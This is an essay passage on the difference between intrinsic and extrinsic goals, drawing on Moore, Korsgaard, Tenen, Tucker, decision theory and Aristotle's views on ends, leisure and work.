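# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Goals: The Distinction, and Why General-Purpose Goals Such as Truth-Seeking Matter for Rational Agency

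## What is the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it for something else?

People want some things for their own sake and other things because of what they lead to. Someone with a toothache who takes a bus to the dentist usually wants the ride and the appointment only as a way to stop the pain. Philosophers have used this distinction since ancient Greece. Ethicists use it to study what makes a life go well, and theorists of rational choice use it to study which of a person's wants reasoning can correct.

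An agent is anyone or anything that acts on what it wants and believes. A goal, or end, is something the agent wants, and a means is whatever the agent does or uses to get it. An intrinsic goal is something an agent wants at least partly for its own sake, while an extrinsic goal is something an agent wants for the sake of something else. In *Choosing Ends* (2008), the philosopher David Schmidtz imagines waking up with the goal of running two miles. The goal is intrinsic if he just wants to be out running and extrinsic if he wants to be healthy and thinks running will help, though someone watching him run could not tell which kind of goal he has.

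Writers use different names for these two kinds of goals. Many philosophers call an intrinsic goal a final end, though "final" here doesn't mean last in time. Others prefer "terminal", and the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* treats "terminal" and "intrinsic" as synonyms. Extrinsic goals are usually called "instrumental". These are the usual pairings, but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has argued that "intrinsic" and "instrumental" belong to two separate distinctions.

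People often miss that a goal can be both intrinsic and extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and who also knows that he would sleep badly if the child were doing poorly. He has two reasons for the same goal. But people who call a desire "instrumental" normally mean that it is *merely* instrumental, so calling the father's wish instrumental sounds like an accusation. It is therefore useful to have a separate term, "merely extrinsic", for a goal the agent would drop if it no longer led to anything else the agent wants.

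### Would you still want it if it led to nothing further?

That definition contains a very old test. If we would still want something to any degree when it led to nothing else, the goal is at least partly intrinsic. Antigone's *What's the Point of Life?* (2025) quotes Aristotle on honour, pleasure and the like, which we choose for the sake of happiness but would be glad to have "although no extraneous advantage resulted from it". Money is an extrinsic goal for most people, because they would lose interest in it if shops stopped accepting it.

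*Theorizing about Desire* (2008), a blog post on the philosophy of desire, gives essentially the same test by asking whether having the thing would really console a person when everything else had failed. If it would, the person wants it for itself. A prisoner who wants a hacksaw, gets one, finds it useless and stays in prison does not think, "Well, at least I got this hacksaw I wanted!" A reader objected in the comments that escape fails the test too, since the man really wants time with his wife and children, and wants even that only as a way to a good and meaningful life. The reply was that many people on their deathbed, with everything else in ruins, could console themselves that at least they had that time with their family.

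To test whether someone wants something for itself, we take away its consequences and see whether they still want it. Adding a terrible consequence can mislead us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, points out in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that he would not save his sister's life if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. In a sense, then, his wish to save her depends on the consequences, but it would be odd to conclude that he wants her alive only as a means to keeping the Earth. He still wants her to live when the black hole and all other consequences are taken away.

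*How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) gives a harder case. A cyclist values a racing bike because it wins races, but also admires it for its own sake, for the sleek shape that makes it fast. If the shape no longer made the bike fast, the cyclist might admire it less, even though the bike was never admired as a mere tool. So a want can fail the test without being merely extrinsic.

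People can also mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two reliably occur together, as Gloor (2015) observes in *Means and Ends*. He suggests a thought experiment that separates them. Someone who thinks they value biodiversity for itself might imagine a rare rodent species whose survival makes no difference to anything else, and ask how much they care whether it survives. This is sensible advice, but it takes a good deal of imagination to follow, and Yudkowsky doubts that people even store the full history of where their values came from.

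### Wanting a thing is not the same as its being good

Whether an agent wants something is a separate question from whether it is worth wanting. The University of Hong Kong's tutorial *Intrinsic values*, written by Norva Lo, separates these questions by asking readers whether they desire anything as an end in itself that they do not think valuable as an end in itself, and many people could name an example.

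Schmidtz defines ends as what people do pursue, not what they ought to pursue. On that definition, a madman who wants a nuclear war for its own sake has an intrinsic goal, and pressing the launch button is an extrinsic goal that serves it. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), which uses it to contrast two families of theory. Desire-based theories ground an agent's reasons in what the agent most wants, so they imply that the madman ought to press the button. Value-based theories ground reasons in what is worth having whether or not anyone wants it, so they presumably do not imply this. Proponents of both can agree that pressing the button is his means and the war is his end, since calling the war an intrinsic goal describes his psychology without praising it.

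### The penicillin example

Yudkowsky's example of the sister also shows how an extrinsic goal depends on belief. She has deadly pneumonia, and her brother wants to save her life and wants to give her penicillin. English uses "want" for both, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he believes it will save her. If he thought the injection would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep the drug away from her.

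Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, can express this formally. It scores each act by its expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act and *o* is a possible outcome. U(o) is the value, or utility, that the agent assigns to that outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability he gives it if he performs the act. The Σ means that the results for all the outcomes are added up. Yudkowsky sets the sister's survival at 1 and her death at 0, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if a cure is worth 100 and no cure is worth 0. Her brother thinks she has a 0.2 chance of recovering without the drug and a 0.9 chance with it.

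EU(give the drug) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

EU(withhold it) = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20

Giving the drug is worth 70 more than withholding it, entirely because it makes a cure more likely. Suppose he learns that her infection is resistant to penicillin. Her chance of recovery is then 0.2 whatever he does, so both acts score 20 and giving the drug is worth no more than withholding it. If he learns instead that she is allergic and that the drug would cut her chance to 0.05, giving it is worth 15 less than withholding it. In both cases the cure is still worth 100 to him, but he loses the extrinsic goal of giving the drug because he has changed his mind about what it would do.

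When only one end is at stake and missing it counts as zero, the sum simplifies to a product. The worth of a means is the difference it makes to the probability of the end, multiplied by the value of the end: (0.9 − 0.2) × 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same relationship without numbers: other things being equal, a rational person's instrumental desire is stronger the more she wants the end and the more useful the means appears. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so an extrinsic goal can lose its worth in two ways. The means may stop making the end more likely, as with the resistant infection, or the person may stop valuing the end. Suppose Kate, a character of Schmidtz's, is training as a surgeon purely for the prestige, and then stops caring about prestige. Her beliefs about surgeons haven't changed, but she has lost her reason for becoming one.

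An intrinsic goal persists even after we learn that we can't achieve it. In an exercise from the University of Hong Kong tutorial, John wants to visit Mary, partly to borrow her car and partly to play with her dog, whose company he wants for its own sake. He doesn't know that the car is at the garage and the dog died last week. When he finds out, he will have no reason left to visit and will hardly mind missing it, but he will be very upset about the dog because he still wants its company.

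The probabilities in the formula are the agent's own, and they can be wrong. If the laboratory knows that the infection is resistant but nobody has told the brother, he still wants to give his sister the drug, even though it won't help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a woman wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that, unknown to her, contains petrol. Her intention to mix it with tonic and drink it fits her beliefs and desires. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a reason to drink it, since some think reasons depend on what the agent believes and others think they depend on the facts. Either way, she would get more of what she wants if she knew what was in the bottle.

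### Causes and parts

A penicillin injection is a causal means because it comes before the recovery and produces it. Flicking a switch to light a room is another. An agent can also do something for an end because it is part of that end, such as playing one measure of a sonata in order to play the whole sonata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both kinds as means, since both help to bring the end about. Tenen calls the second kind "constitutive means", a term taken from the philosopher Robert Audi, and gives the example of someone who values a cup of sugar for the sake of having a cake.

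Schmidtz's run can be constitutive too. If he runs because he wants aerobic exercise, the running is itself the exercise, not a step that leads to exercise later. He could have used his stationary bicycle instead, but he has to do some particular activity to get any exercise at all.

It is at least possible to imagine achieving an end without a particular causal means. A prisoner who wants a hacksaw so that he can escape would not need it if a guard left the door unlocked. A pianist who plays the slow movement for the sake of playing the whole sonata cannot leave it out, because the movement is part of the sonata. The hacksaw and the slow movement are both extrinsic goals, but they are related to their ends in different ways. The pianist may also love the slow movement for itself, in which case it is both an intrinsic and an extrinsic goal.

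### Counting the same value twice

Most plans have more than one step, which makes it tempting to miscalculate their value. Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate, knows that the supermarket has some, and so puts his car keys in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, so he takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza.

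Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, set out the usual way to value the steps of such a plan. Each step has an intrinsic utility, which is often zero. It also has an extrinsic utility, found by taking the total utility of each of its direct consequences and weighting it by its probability. Add the two and the result is the step's own total. The calculation starts at the end of the chain and works back. (They go on to show that it fails where the strength of a desire itself alters the outcome, a problem for pleasures in particular. For car keys it does well enough.)

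Suppose the chocolate is worth 10, the driver enjoys driving enough to give it an intrinsic value of 2, and every step is certain to lead to the next. Reaching the supermarket is worth 10, because the chocolate is there. Driving is worth 12, because it is worth 2 in itself and leads to the 10. Having the keys is also worth 12. Each figure is correct, but adding them all to the value of the chocolate makes the trip seem to be worth 44, when the driver gets only a pleasant drive and some chocolate, worth 12. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns that a sum of instrumental values across a web of causes has no clear meaning, because it may count the same value more than once. The prisoner who escapes with a hacksaw gets no more of what he wanted than the one who walks out through an open door. Adding the value of parts to the value of a whole risks the same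 double-counting, since whatever the slow movement contributes to the sonata is already included in the sonata's value.

Yudkowsky argues that keeping track of extrinsic values saves work, even if they add nothing to the total. The bare formula goes directly from acts to outcomes and doesn't include extrinsic values. They become useful when the world is regular enough that some intermediate state tends to lead to the end however one reached it. A planner can then aim for that state without working out the whole future each time. This shortcut has limits, because how one reaches the state can still matter. Getting into the car is a good subgoal, for example, but not if it means ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

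### Goals that serve many ends

Some intermediate states are useful for many different ends. Someone who wanted the sister dead would need to know what penicillin does to her just as much as her brother does. The two could share the same P while disagreeing completely about U. Kusser and Spohn mention beliefs as an example of something that often has only instrumental value, because beliefs make decisions better informed, and an agent has to make decisions whatever its goals are.

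A generalisable extrinsic goal is one that helps with a wide range of possible ends. An agent may not yet know what it will want in the long run, like Schmidtz's Kate, a teenager who wanted a career but had no idea which one. It can still see that certain things would help with most of the ends it might come to have. So it has a reason to pursue those things now, if that doesn't mean giving up too much, without first choosing a distant end and ranking its options by how well they serve it. Truth-seeking, which means trying to form accurate beliefs and correct false ones, is the leading candidate for such a goal, because every extrinsic goal depends on a belief about what leads to what.

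## How should the line between intrinsic and extrinsic be drawn?

Wanting a thing for its own sake is a fact about the person, but many philosophers use "intrinsic" to describe the value a thing has because of what it is like in itself. These are different ideas, though moral philosophers long treated them as one. Suppose a woman treasures her grandmother's ring. She wants it for itself and has no further use in mind, but she treasures it because it was her grandmother's, which no jeweller could discover by examining it. Is keeping the ring an intrinsic goal?

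### Moore's isolation test

The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave the stricter idea its classic definition. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), he called a kind of value intrinsic when it "depends solely on the intrinsic nature" of whatever has it. He meant that the same thing cannot have this value in some circumstances and lack it in others, and that anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree. A perfect copy of a vase therefore has all the intrinsic value of the original.

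Moore distinguished being intrinsic from being objective. If "better" simply meant "favoured by evolution", which of two types of creature was better would be an objective matter, independent of anyone's feelings. But evolution might favour the other type in different circumstances, so the better type would become the worse one without any change in what it is like. Moore thought that people who insist on the objectivity of goodness would dislike this theory as much as the view that goodness is a matter of feeling. He concluded that they really want goodness to be intrinsic.

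In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore had already proposed that we find out what has such value by considering which things we would judge good if they existed "by themselves, in absolute isolation" (quoted in Dussault, 2014, *Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value*). He recommended this test to keep us from assuming that whatever we cannot do without must be good in itself. For example, we can hardly do without money, but a universe containing only money would be worthless.

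Moore also used the method against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), he argued that hedonists must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. He found this absurd, though a determined hedonist could accept it.

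Asking whether we would still want something if it led to nothing further removes only its consequences. Moore asks whether it would be good if it existed entirely alone, which also removes its history, its owners and everything it might be rarer than. A hacksaw fails both tests. The grandmother's ring passes the first, because its owner would still want it if it led to nothing, but it fails Moore's, because in a universe that had never contained her grandmother it would be an ordinary ring. Moore assumed that whatever is good as an end would still be good in isolation, and the ring gives some reason to doubt this.

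### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had confused two distinctions. The first is about where a thing's goodness comes from. Its value is intrinsic if the thing has it in itself, and extrinsic if it comes from some other source. The second is about whether we value things as ends or as means. The traditional contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" takes one term from each distinction, so the two terms are not opposites.

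*Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) explains why Korsgaard thought this confusion was harmful. If having intrinsic value is just being somebody's end, then whatever anyone pursues for its own sake is intrinsically good, which makes goodness too subjective. If instead ends are good only when they have intrinsic value, their goodness has nothing to do with whether anyone cares about them, which Korsgaard found mysterious. Korsgaard thought Immanuel Kant had a better view. People want happiness for its own sake, but Kant held that it is good only when it accompanies a good will. Happiness is then an end whose goodness depends on something outside it.

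Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations. Most of the examples below are Langton's.

| | Someone values it as an end | Someone values it only as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Its value is intrinsic** | A person whose friend loves her for her own sake | A person whom a schemer uses in his plans |
| **Its value is extrinsic** | Money that a miser loves for its own sake | A Picasso whose owner wants only to impress his friends |

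Langton also mentions a tattered teddy bear that a child values for its own sake, though it has no value at all. It does not fit in the table.

Moore could accept every entry in the table, because it records how people do value things, and people, including the miser, make mistakes. The harder question is what deserves to be valued in each way. If something is good in itself, it is presumably worth valuing for its own sake, so nothing with intrinsic value would deserve to be treated only as a means. The remaining case is the miser's cell, where something is valued for its own sake because of how it is related to other things. Moore has to deny that anything is really worth valuing in this way.

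Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that some final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, isn't intrinsic. But they think Korsgaard's main argument for this fails. She said that the source of an end's value may lie outside it, in our desire for it. "Source" can mean either the features a thing's value depends on or whatever makes those features give it value. Similarly, whether a chess move is legal depends on the position on the board, but our conventions make such moves legal in such positions. Our desires might confer value on a sunset even if we desire it entirely for its colours. Its value would then still depend on what the sunset is like, as Moore's principle requires. A counterexample needs something that we value for its own sake because of its relation to something else.

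Langton accepts Korsgaard's separation but thinks it needs more categories. For example, Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He doesn't value it as an end, or as a means, since he doesn't value it for its effects. Valuing something for the sake of something else is therefore broader than valuing it as a means. Langton also points out that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered what it could do, so "instrumental" can describe the value a thing has as well as the way people value it.

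### The coat, the pen and the dress

Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, and they might list it among the things they have always wanted, alongside travel and peace of mind. So they want it for more than warmth. Yet if people never felt the cold, nobody would care about coats. Korsgaard concludes that people can value such a coat partly for its own sake, but only on the condition that it is useful. She says the same of handsome china and enamelled frying pans.

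Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen stopped being useful long ago, but Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value it for its own sake now because of that history. In the passage Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Kagan adds that the world is richer for the pen's existence and that destroying it would make the world worse.

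Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that admirers of Princess Diana value just because it was hers. One might object that the admirers value it only as a means of feeling connected to her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for connection may explain how the admirers came to value the dress without being their reason for valuing it. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people prize because no human has touched it. People could go on valuing such a place even if they could never visit it, and so could never use it to connect with anything.

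Rarity is another relation of this kind. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley observed that the Post Office could destroy the value of a rare stamp by printing a few hundred million more, without altering the stamp itself. He concluded that the stamp isn't valuable for its own sake, but this assumes that anything valuable for its own sake owes that value to what it is like in itself, which is the point in dispute. Michael Zimmerman, who defends Moore, asks a better question: why should rarity make a stamp valuable for its own sake when its usefulness for sending letters doesn't? Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry but leave it unanswered, since they aim to show that such values are possible, not to say which things have them.

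The disagreement over memorabilia also arises over pleasure. Suppose someone enjoys watching a rival suffer. A follower of Moore can say that the pleasure is good, as pleasure always is, but that the larger situation of one person enjoying another's pain is bad. Moore allowed for this with his principle of organic unities, which says that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His opponents, called conditionalists, say that the pleasure itself is bad because it is pleasure in someone's suffering. One of their reasons, Tenen reports, is that when we condemn such a person, we condemn the enjoyment and not merely its combination with the suffering.

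### The dress, or the fact that it exists?

Zimmerman's defence of Moore starts from the claim that only states can have final value, not objects such as dresses and pens. A state is something's being a certain way, such as the dress's being in a museum. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe how this preserves Moore's principle. On this view, when we call the dress valuable for its own sake because it was Diana's, we are really praising the state in which a dress of Diana's exists. Her connection with the dress is external to the dress but internal to that state, just as having four seats is internal to a car, so the state has its value because of what it is like in itself. W. D. Ross, a contemporary of Moore's, would have treated Korsgaard's frying pan in much the same way, by assigning final value to the fact that the pan plays a certain part in our lives.

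This view makes the theory of value simpler, because values are easier to add up if everything that has value is of the same kind. It also fits the idea that to be valuable is to be worth preferring. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers the state of having or eating the apple.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this view gets the order of explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that Zimmerman's side can say whether the valuable state is that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or just that nobody deliberately destroys it. Someone could cherish the dress without thinking that the world is better for having it. People not only prefer valuable things but also love, admire and protect them, and they direct these attitudes at the things themselves.

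This seems right as an account of how people treasure things, which is awkward for Zimmerman. A widow who keeps her husband's watch is attached to the watch, and she would not describe herself as attached to a state of affairs.

### Tucker's objection

Miles Tucker thinks the coat, the pen and the dress fail as examples of final value by the standards of the philosophers who rely on them. On one common account, a thing's value is final only if it does not derive from the value of something else. Kagan says most or all of the pen's final value is due to its instrumental role. But the pen had instrumental value only because the good it brought about was valuable, so its supposed final value depends on the value of something else and isn't final. The coat fails for the same reason, since Korsgaard herself calls a coat "essentially instrumental".

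The dress needs separate treatment because Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say it is valuable just because it was Diana's, and never say that its value comes from its usefulness. Tucker replies that if Diana had been a villain, the value of the dress would have been different, so it must depend on the value of her life and actions. He argues similarly against the view that final value belongs to whatever it is fitting to care about for its own sake, and against the view that it belongs to whatever contributes directly to the value of the world. He concludes that all three objects have sentimental value, which he distinguishes from final value.

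A defender of the examples might say that final value can depend partly on the value of other things, as long as it doesn't depend on that alone. Tucker replies persuasively that this would give final value to a knife and nearly every other tool, since a knife's usefulness depends partly on the value of what we do with it and partly on the shape of its blade.

Still, Tucker's argument depends on reading "for its own sake" as "not because anything else has value", and the examples give reason to doubt that reading. The woman with the ring would not care about it if she hadn't loved her grandmother, but it doesn't follow that she keeps it to do her grandmother some good or to get anything else. The ring is not a tool for serving that attachment. The untouched wilderness is also a difficulty for Tucker, since its value could depend on the absence of human beings without depending on their being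 good. He claims only that nearly all of the familiar examples fail, and the wilderness may be an exception.

### Are the two sides using the same concept?

Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, suspects that much of this dispute is a misunderstanding. Followers of Moore want to rank lives, outcomes and whole worlds, so they need a value that belongs to states of affairs, comes in degrees, can be negative and gives us reason to bring more of it about. Followers of Kant want to know how we should treat people and other things, so they have in mind a value that belongs to the people or things themselves and calls for respect. They usually deny that one person has more of it than another or that we increase it by producing more people. Bradley compares this to someone saying that everything with mass has the same mass, which would make us suspect that they were talking about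 something other than mass.

He uses an example to show that a person's value doesn't simply pass to the states that include her. Jane might be mildly happy for ten seconds, extremely happy for ten years or extremely unhappy for ten years. If each of these states got its value from Jane's own value, all three would be equally good, because she is equally a part of each, but they obviously aren't. Jane deserves respect in all three cases, and that is separate from how good each state is.

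Bradley's proposal works well for people but less well for Lincoln's pen. He suggests that the pen may deserve a certain treatment without adding to the value of the world, which would let Kagan and Moore both be right. But Kagan explicitly said that the world is richer for the pen, so he was making a claim about Moore's kind of value. Bradley admits that his reply might therefore fail, but thinks it at least obliges Kagan to show that a pen could make the world better just by existing.

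### Tenen's account of valuing

Tenen asks what it is to value something finally, or for its own sake, rather than what has final value. He wants an answer that leaves open whether heirlooms qualify, so he rejects several familiar tests.

Tenen argues that we can't draw the line by asking whether a person would accept a replacement. In one example, Candace loses her partner's ring, a gift from the partner's grandmother. She cares about the ring only because holding it gives her partner a special joy, but no other ring will do that, so it is irreplaceable to her even though she doesn't value it for its own sake. Conversely, someone can value a pleasure for itself and be content with another just like it. Tenen also rejects Gerald Gaus's proposal that we value a thing for its own sake when we are disposed to feel positive emotion towards it, and merely instrumentally when we have no such emotional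 disposition. People get angry with a car that breaks down just after a repair, even though they value it only for getting them about.

Tenen proposes that to value something non-finally is to be prone to treat one's desire that it contribute to something else as a reason to act, for example by buying, protecting or repairing it. This covers both causal and constitutive means. The desire alone isn't enough. A window shopper might love to use an expensive coat, but if she doesn't treat this as a reason to buy it, she doesn't value the coat for its use. Judging that something would be useful isn't enough either. A student may know he should go to the library before an exam, but if he has no desire to go and is set on a party, he doesn't value the library for the sake of the exam. A person can value something in this sense without thinking about it. People value the wiring in their refrigerator,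 for example, because they would want it repaired if they learned it was faulty.

Someone who values a thing finally, or for its own sake, has at least some reasons that concern the thing itself rather than a further desire it serves. Tenen's cyclist, for example, admires a racing bike for the shape that makes it fast. If the cyclist maintains the bike to win races, the reason comes from the desire to win. If the cyclist maintains it because it is a fine piece of engineering, the reason concerns the bike, even though its speed is what makes it a fine piece of engineering. Asking why the cyclist looks after the bike distinguishes these cases. Asking whether the cyclist would still admire it if it were slow would wrongly suggest that the cyclist doesn't value it finally.

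Tenen intends this as an account of valuing, which he thinks involves some reflection, so he allows infants and animals only an early, incomplete form of it. A theory of goals can drop the requirement of reflection. A dog that brings its lead in order to get a walk has an extrinsic goal whether or not it can reflect on its reasons. The part of Tenen's account that matters for goals is the desire that one thing contribute to another.

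### Which distinction does a theory of goals need?

The line should be drawn between wanting something as an end and wanting it as a means, because this distinction determines how an agent's goals change when its beliefs do. Suppose a miser wants coins as an end, while his neighbours want them as a means. If they all learn that the currency is about to become worthless, the miser will go on wanting his coins, and his neighbours will try to get rid of theirs. His coins and theirs have the same sort of value, from the same source, so knowing that source would not let us predict who will keep them.

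The dispute about states and objects also matters less for goals than for value in general. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that ends are never things, which is why they prefer "for its own sake" to "as an end" when they discuss the dress. A person can cherish a dress, but her goal has to be something like keeping it safe. Once we describe the goal this way, it can include the dress's relation to Diana.

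Decision theory handles such goals easily. Suppose a collector assigns a utility of 100 to having Diana's dress and 10 to having a perfect replica. The two dresses are exactly alike, so by Moore's definition they have the same intrinsic value, and the difference of 90 must come from something else. Yet she may want the original for its own sake. If she discovers that the dress in her wardrobe is the replica, she will lose most of her interest in it. The brother who learned that penicillin wouldn't work lost a means to what he wanted, but the collector has learned that she doesn't have the thing she wants, and she will probably start looking for it.

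The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Zimmerman and Bradley revised in June 2025, concedes that "final value" is the more suitable name for the value a thing has for its own sake. Out of respect for tradition, it still calls this value "intrinsic" and calls the value a thing has for the sake of something else "extrinsic." It leaves open whether intrinsic value always depends on what a thing is like in itself. The same convention suits goals, so the woman who wants to keep her grandmother's ring has an intrinsic goal, wherever the ring's value comes from.

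Whether a belief is true usually depends on things outside the believer's head. Two people could have exactly similar beliefs about the weather in their own towns, and one could be right and the other wrong. If the value of an intrinsic goal had to lie entirely within the belief, nobody could have the intrinsic goal of believing what is true about the weather. But people plainly can want that for its own sake, whether or not they have good reason to.

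## What did Aristotle say about ends, drudgery and leisure?

Aristotle, who taught in Athens in the fourth century BC, also sorted goals by why people want them. He used this distinction to rank the crafts, to dismiss a life spent making money and to defend slavery. The main texts are the *Nicomachean Ethics*, on the good life, and the *Politics*, on the good city. Scholars cite both by the page, column and line of a nineteenth-century Greek edition, so 1094a3 means page 1094, left-hand column, line 3.

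### Activities and products

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with the claim that every craft, inquiry and action aims at some good. Aristotle adds that some ends are activities, while others are products separate from the activities that produce them (1094a3–6). Shipbuilding aims at a ship and medicine at health, whereas someone who dances for pleasure isn't trying to produce anything. When there is a separate product, he says, it is naturally better than the activity.

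Crafts also serve other crafts. Bridle-makers work for riders, and cavalrymen ride for the general, whose end is victory. Aristotle concludes at 1094a14–16 that the higher craft has the preferable end, because people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher one. He then remarks that it makes no difference whether these ends are activities or products. This means that an activity without a product isn't automatically an end in itself, since a cavalryman may ride only to win the battle. A shipwright may also love building ships for its own sake, even though the work has a product.

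### Three grades of ends

In Book I, chapter 7, at 1097a25–b6, Aristotle ranks ends by how final they are. The Greek word, *teleios*, also means "complete". People choose wealth, flutes and tools in general for the sake of something else. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. They always choose happiness for itself and never for the sake of anything else, so he calls it final without qualification. He had already argued, at 1094a18–21, that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something else.

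The middle grade contains goals that are both intrinsic and extrinsic. Courage, for example, can be chosen both for itself and for the sake of happiness. This is easier to understand given that by happiness, or *eudaimonia*, Aristotle meant living well, not a mood. He defines it at 1098a16–18 as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. If living well consists partly in acting bravely, brave acts are constitutive means to happiness, since they are part of it as the slow movement is part of the sonata.

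Aristotle also says, at 1097b16–20, that we should not count happiness as one good among others, because adding even the smallest good would then improve it. This fits the same reading, since adding courage to a happiness that already includes it would count courage twice. Scholars still disagree about whether happiness includes all these goods, because in Book X Aristotle seems to identify happiness with a single activity, contemplation.

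Aristotle never ranks money above the lowest grade of ends. In I.5, he considers lives devoted to enjoyment, politics and contemplation, then dismisses the life of making money in a few lines (1096a5–7). He says that wealth is merely useful and that the life is "one undertaken under compulsion", in W. D. Ross's 1908 translation. The Greek word is *biaios*, from *bia*, meaning force. The word is surprising, since nobody forces most merchants to trade. Aristotle himself says in III.1 that an action is forced when its origin lies outside the agent and the agent contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off, but merchants contribute a great deal to what they do.

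Pascal Brixel (2023), in *Freedom, Desire, and Necessity*, suggests that the compulsion consists in having to do something merely as a means. He follows the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that Aristotle judged ways of life by an idea of freedom as well as an idea of the good. On this reading, a merchant who trades only to get what money buys is compelled, even though he chose his occupation.

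### Why work aims at leisure

Amusement is a stronger rival to happiness than money as the end of life, because people plainly choose it for itself. Aristotle notes in X.6 that it often harms them by leading them to neglect their bodies and property (1176b9–11). A game of dice therefore passes the test of whether people would still want it if it led to nothing further. But Aristotle denies that amusement can be the end of life. He argues that it would be absurd to take trouble and suffer hardship all one's life in order to play (1176b27–1177a1). In his view, people relax because they cannot work continuously, so they relax for the sake of activity.

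In her essay *In Search of the Leisure Class*, for the magazine Liberties, the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses this passage and asks whether we work in order to rest or rest in order to work. Working in order to rest is backwards, like cooking dinner in order to go grocery shopping again. But saying that we rest in order to work leaves open what the work is for.

Callard uses "work" broadly, for any activity that manages constraints and trade-offs in pursuit of something socially valuable. It covers getting small children into snow gear and keeping a friendly face at a party. She argues that work cannot be for the sake of more work, because that only postpones the question of what work is for, and that it cannot be for the sake of rest if rest is for the sake of work. She concludes that people must do some activity for its own sake, and that this is what Aristotle called leisure.

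Callard's argument against work for the sake of work is convincing. If a woman works today only so that she can work tomorrow, and tomorrow only so that she can work the day after, we still don't know why she works at all. But Callard has shown only that a worker needs some goal beyond being able to go on working, not that she needs leisure. She might work for something that isn't an activity of hers, such as her children's survival, or she might work partly because she likes the work.

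The Greek word for leisure is *scholē*, the source of the English "school", and it doesn't mean free time here. Callard tells her students that they are leading lives of leisure. They object that there is nothing leisurely about exams and compulsory chapters of Aristotle. She thinks they mean that school isn't restful, which is true, but she says it isn't work either, because students forget most of what they learn and any useful skills are a side effect. A video game wouldn't be work either, she says, if it gave its players a fighter pilot's reflexes without their knowing. An activity's results may not be the reason anyone does it, though a student who only wants the degree might reasonably say that school is work.

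*Leisure and Play in Aristotle's Ideal State* also insists that leisure isn't idleness, and that a lawgiver therefore has to provide citizens with suitable ways to occupy it. Translators have struggled to convey this distinction. Where Aristotle says that happiness seems to lie in leisure (X.7, 1177b4), the Arabic version of the *Ethics* has *baṭāla*, which can also mean idleness or unemployment, according to the Glossarium Graeco-Arabicum's *Glossary*. Aristotle goes on to say that we are busy so that we can have leisure, just as we make war so that we can live in peace.

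*Aristotle on Work vs. Leisure* quotes the lines that follow, 1177b6–18, where Aristotle observes that nobody chooses to fight a war for its own sake. Politicians too seek something beyond politics, such as power, honours or the happiness of their fellow citizens. He grants that political and military acts are the noblest of virtuous actions, but says they are unleisurely and not worth choosing for their own sake. This is hard to reconcile with I.7, where people choose every virtue for itself. Perhaps he means only that such acts always have a further purpose as well, which would return them to the middle grade, but his words are stronger than that.

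The *Politics* has more on why amusement is so easily mistaken for the end of life. In VIII.3, Aristotle compares it to a medicine that people should take at suitable times to recover from work. In VIII.5 he notes that amusement and the true end of life have something in common, since neither is for the sake of any future good. But amusement relieves toil that is already past. Someone who collapses in front of a game after a hard week isn't trying to get anything out of it, so the game feels like an end in itself. (In the *Ethics* people relax in order to work again, which is a slightly different account.)

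All this concerns what amusement is good for, which may differ from why people pursue it. A woman may play chess every Sunday without ever thinking about work on Monday. Chess is then an intrinsic goal of hers, even if it also keeps her fit for work. Aristotle's objection must be that chess isn't worth organising a life around, which a keen enough player could dispute.

### Free and servile occupations

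In *Politics* VIII.2, while discussing what children should learn, Aristotle calls an occupation vulgar if it makes a free person's body, soul or mind less fit for virtue. He includes all paid work because he thinks it absorbs and degrades the mind. He adds that even subjects suitable for free people become harmful if someone studies them too closely in order to master them.

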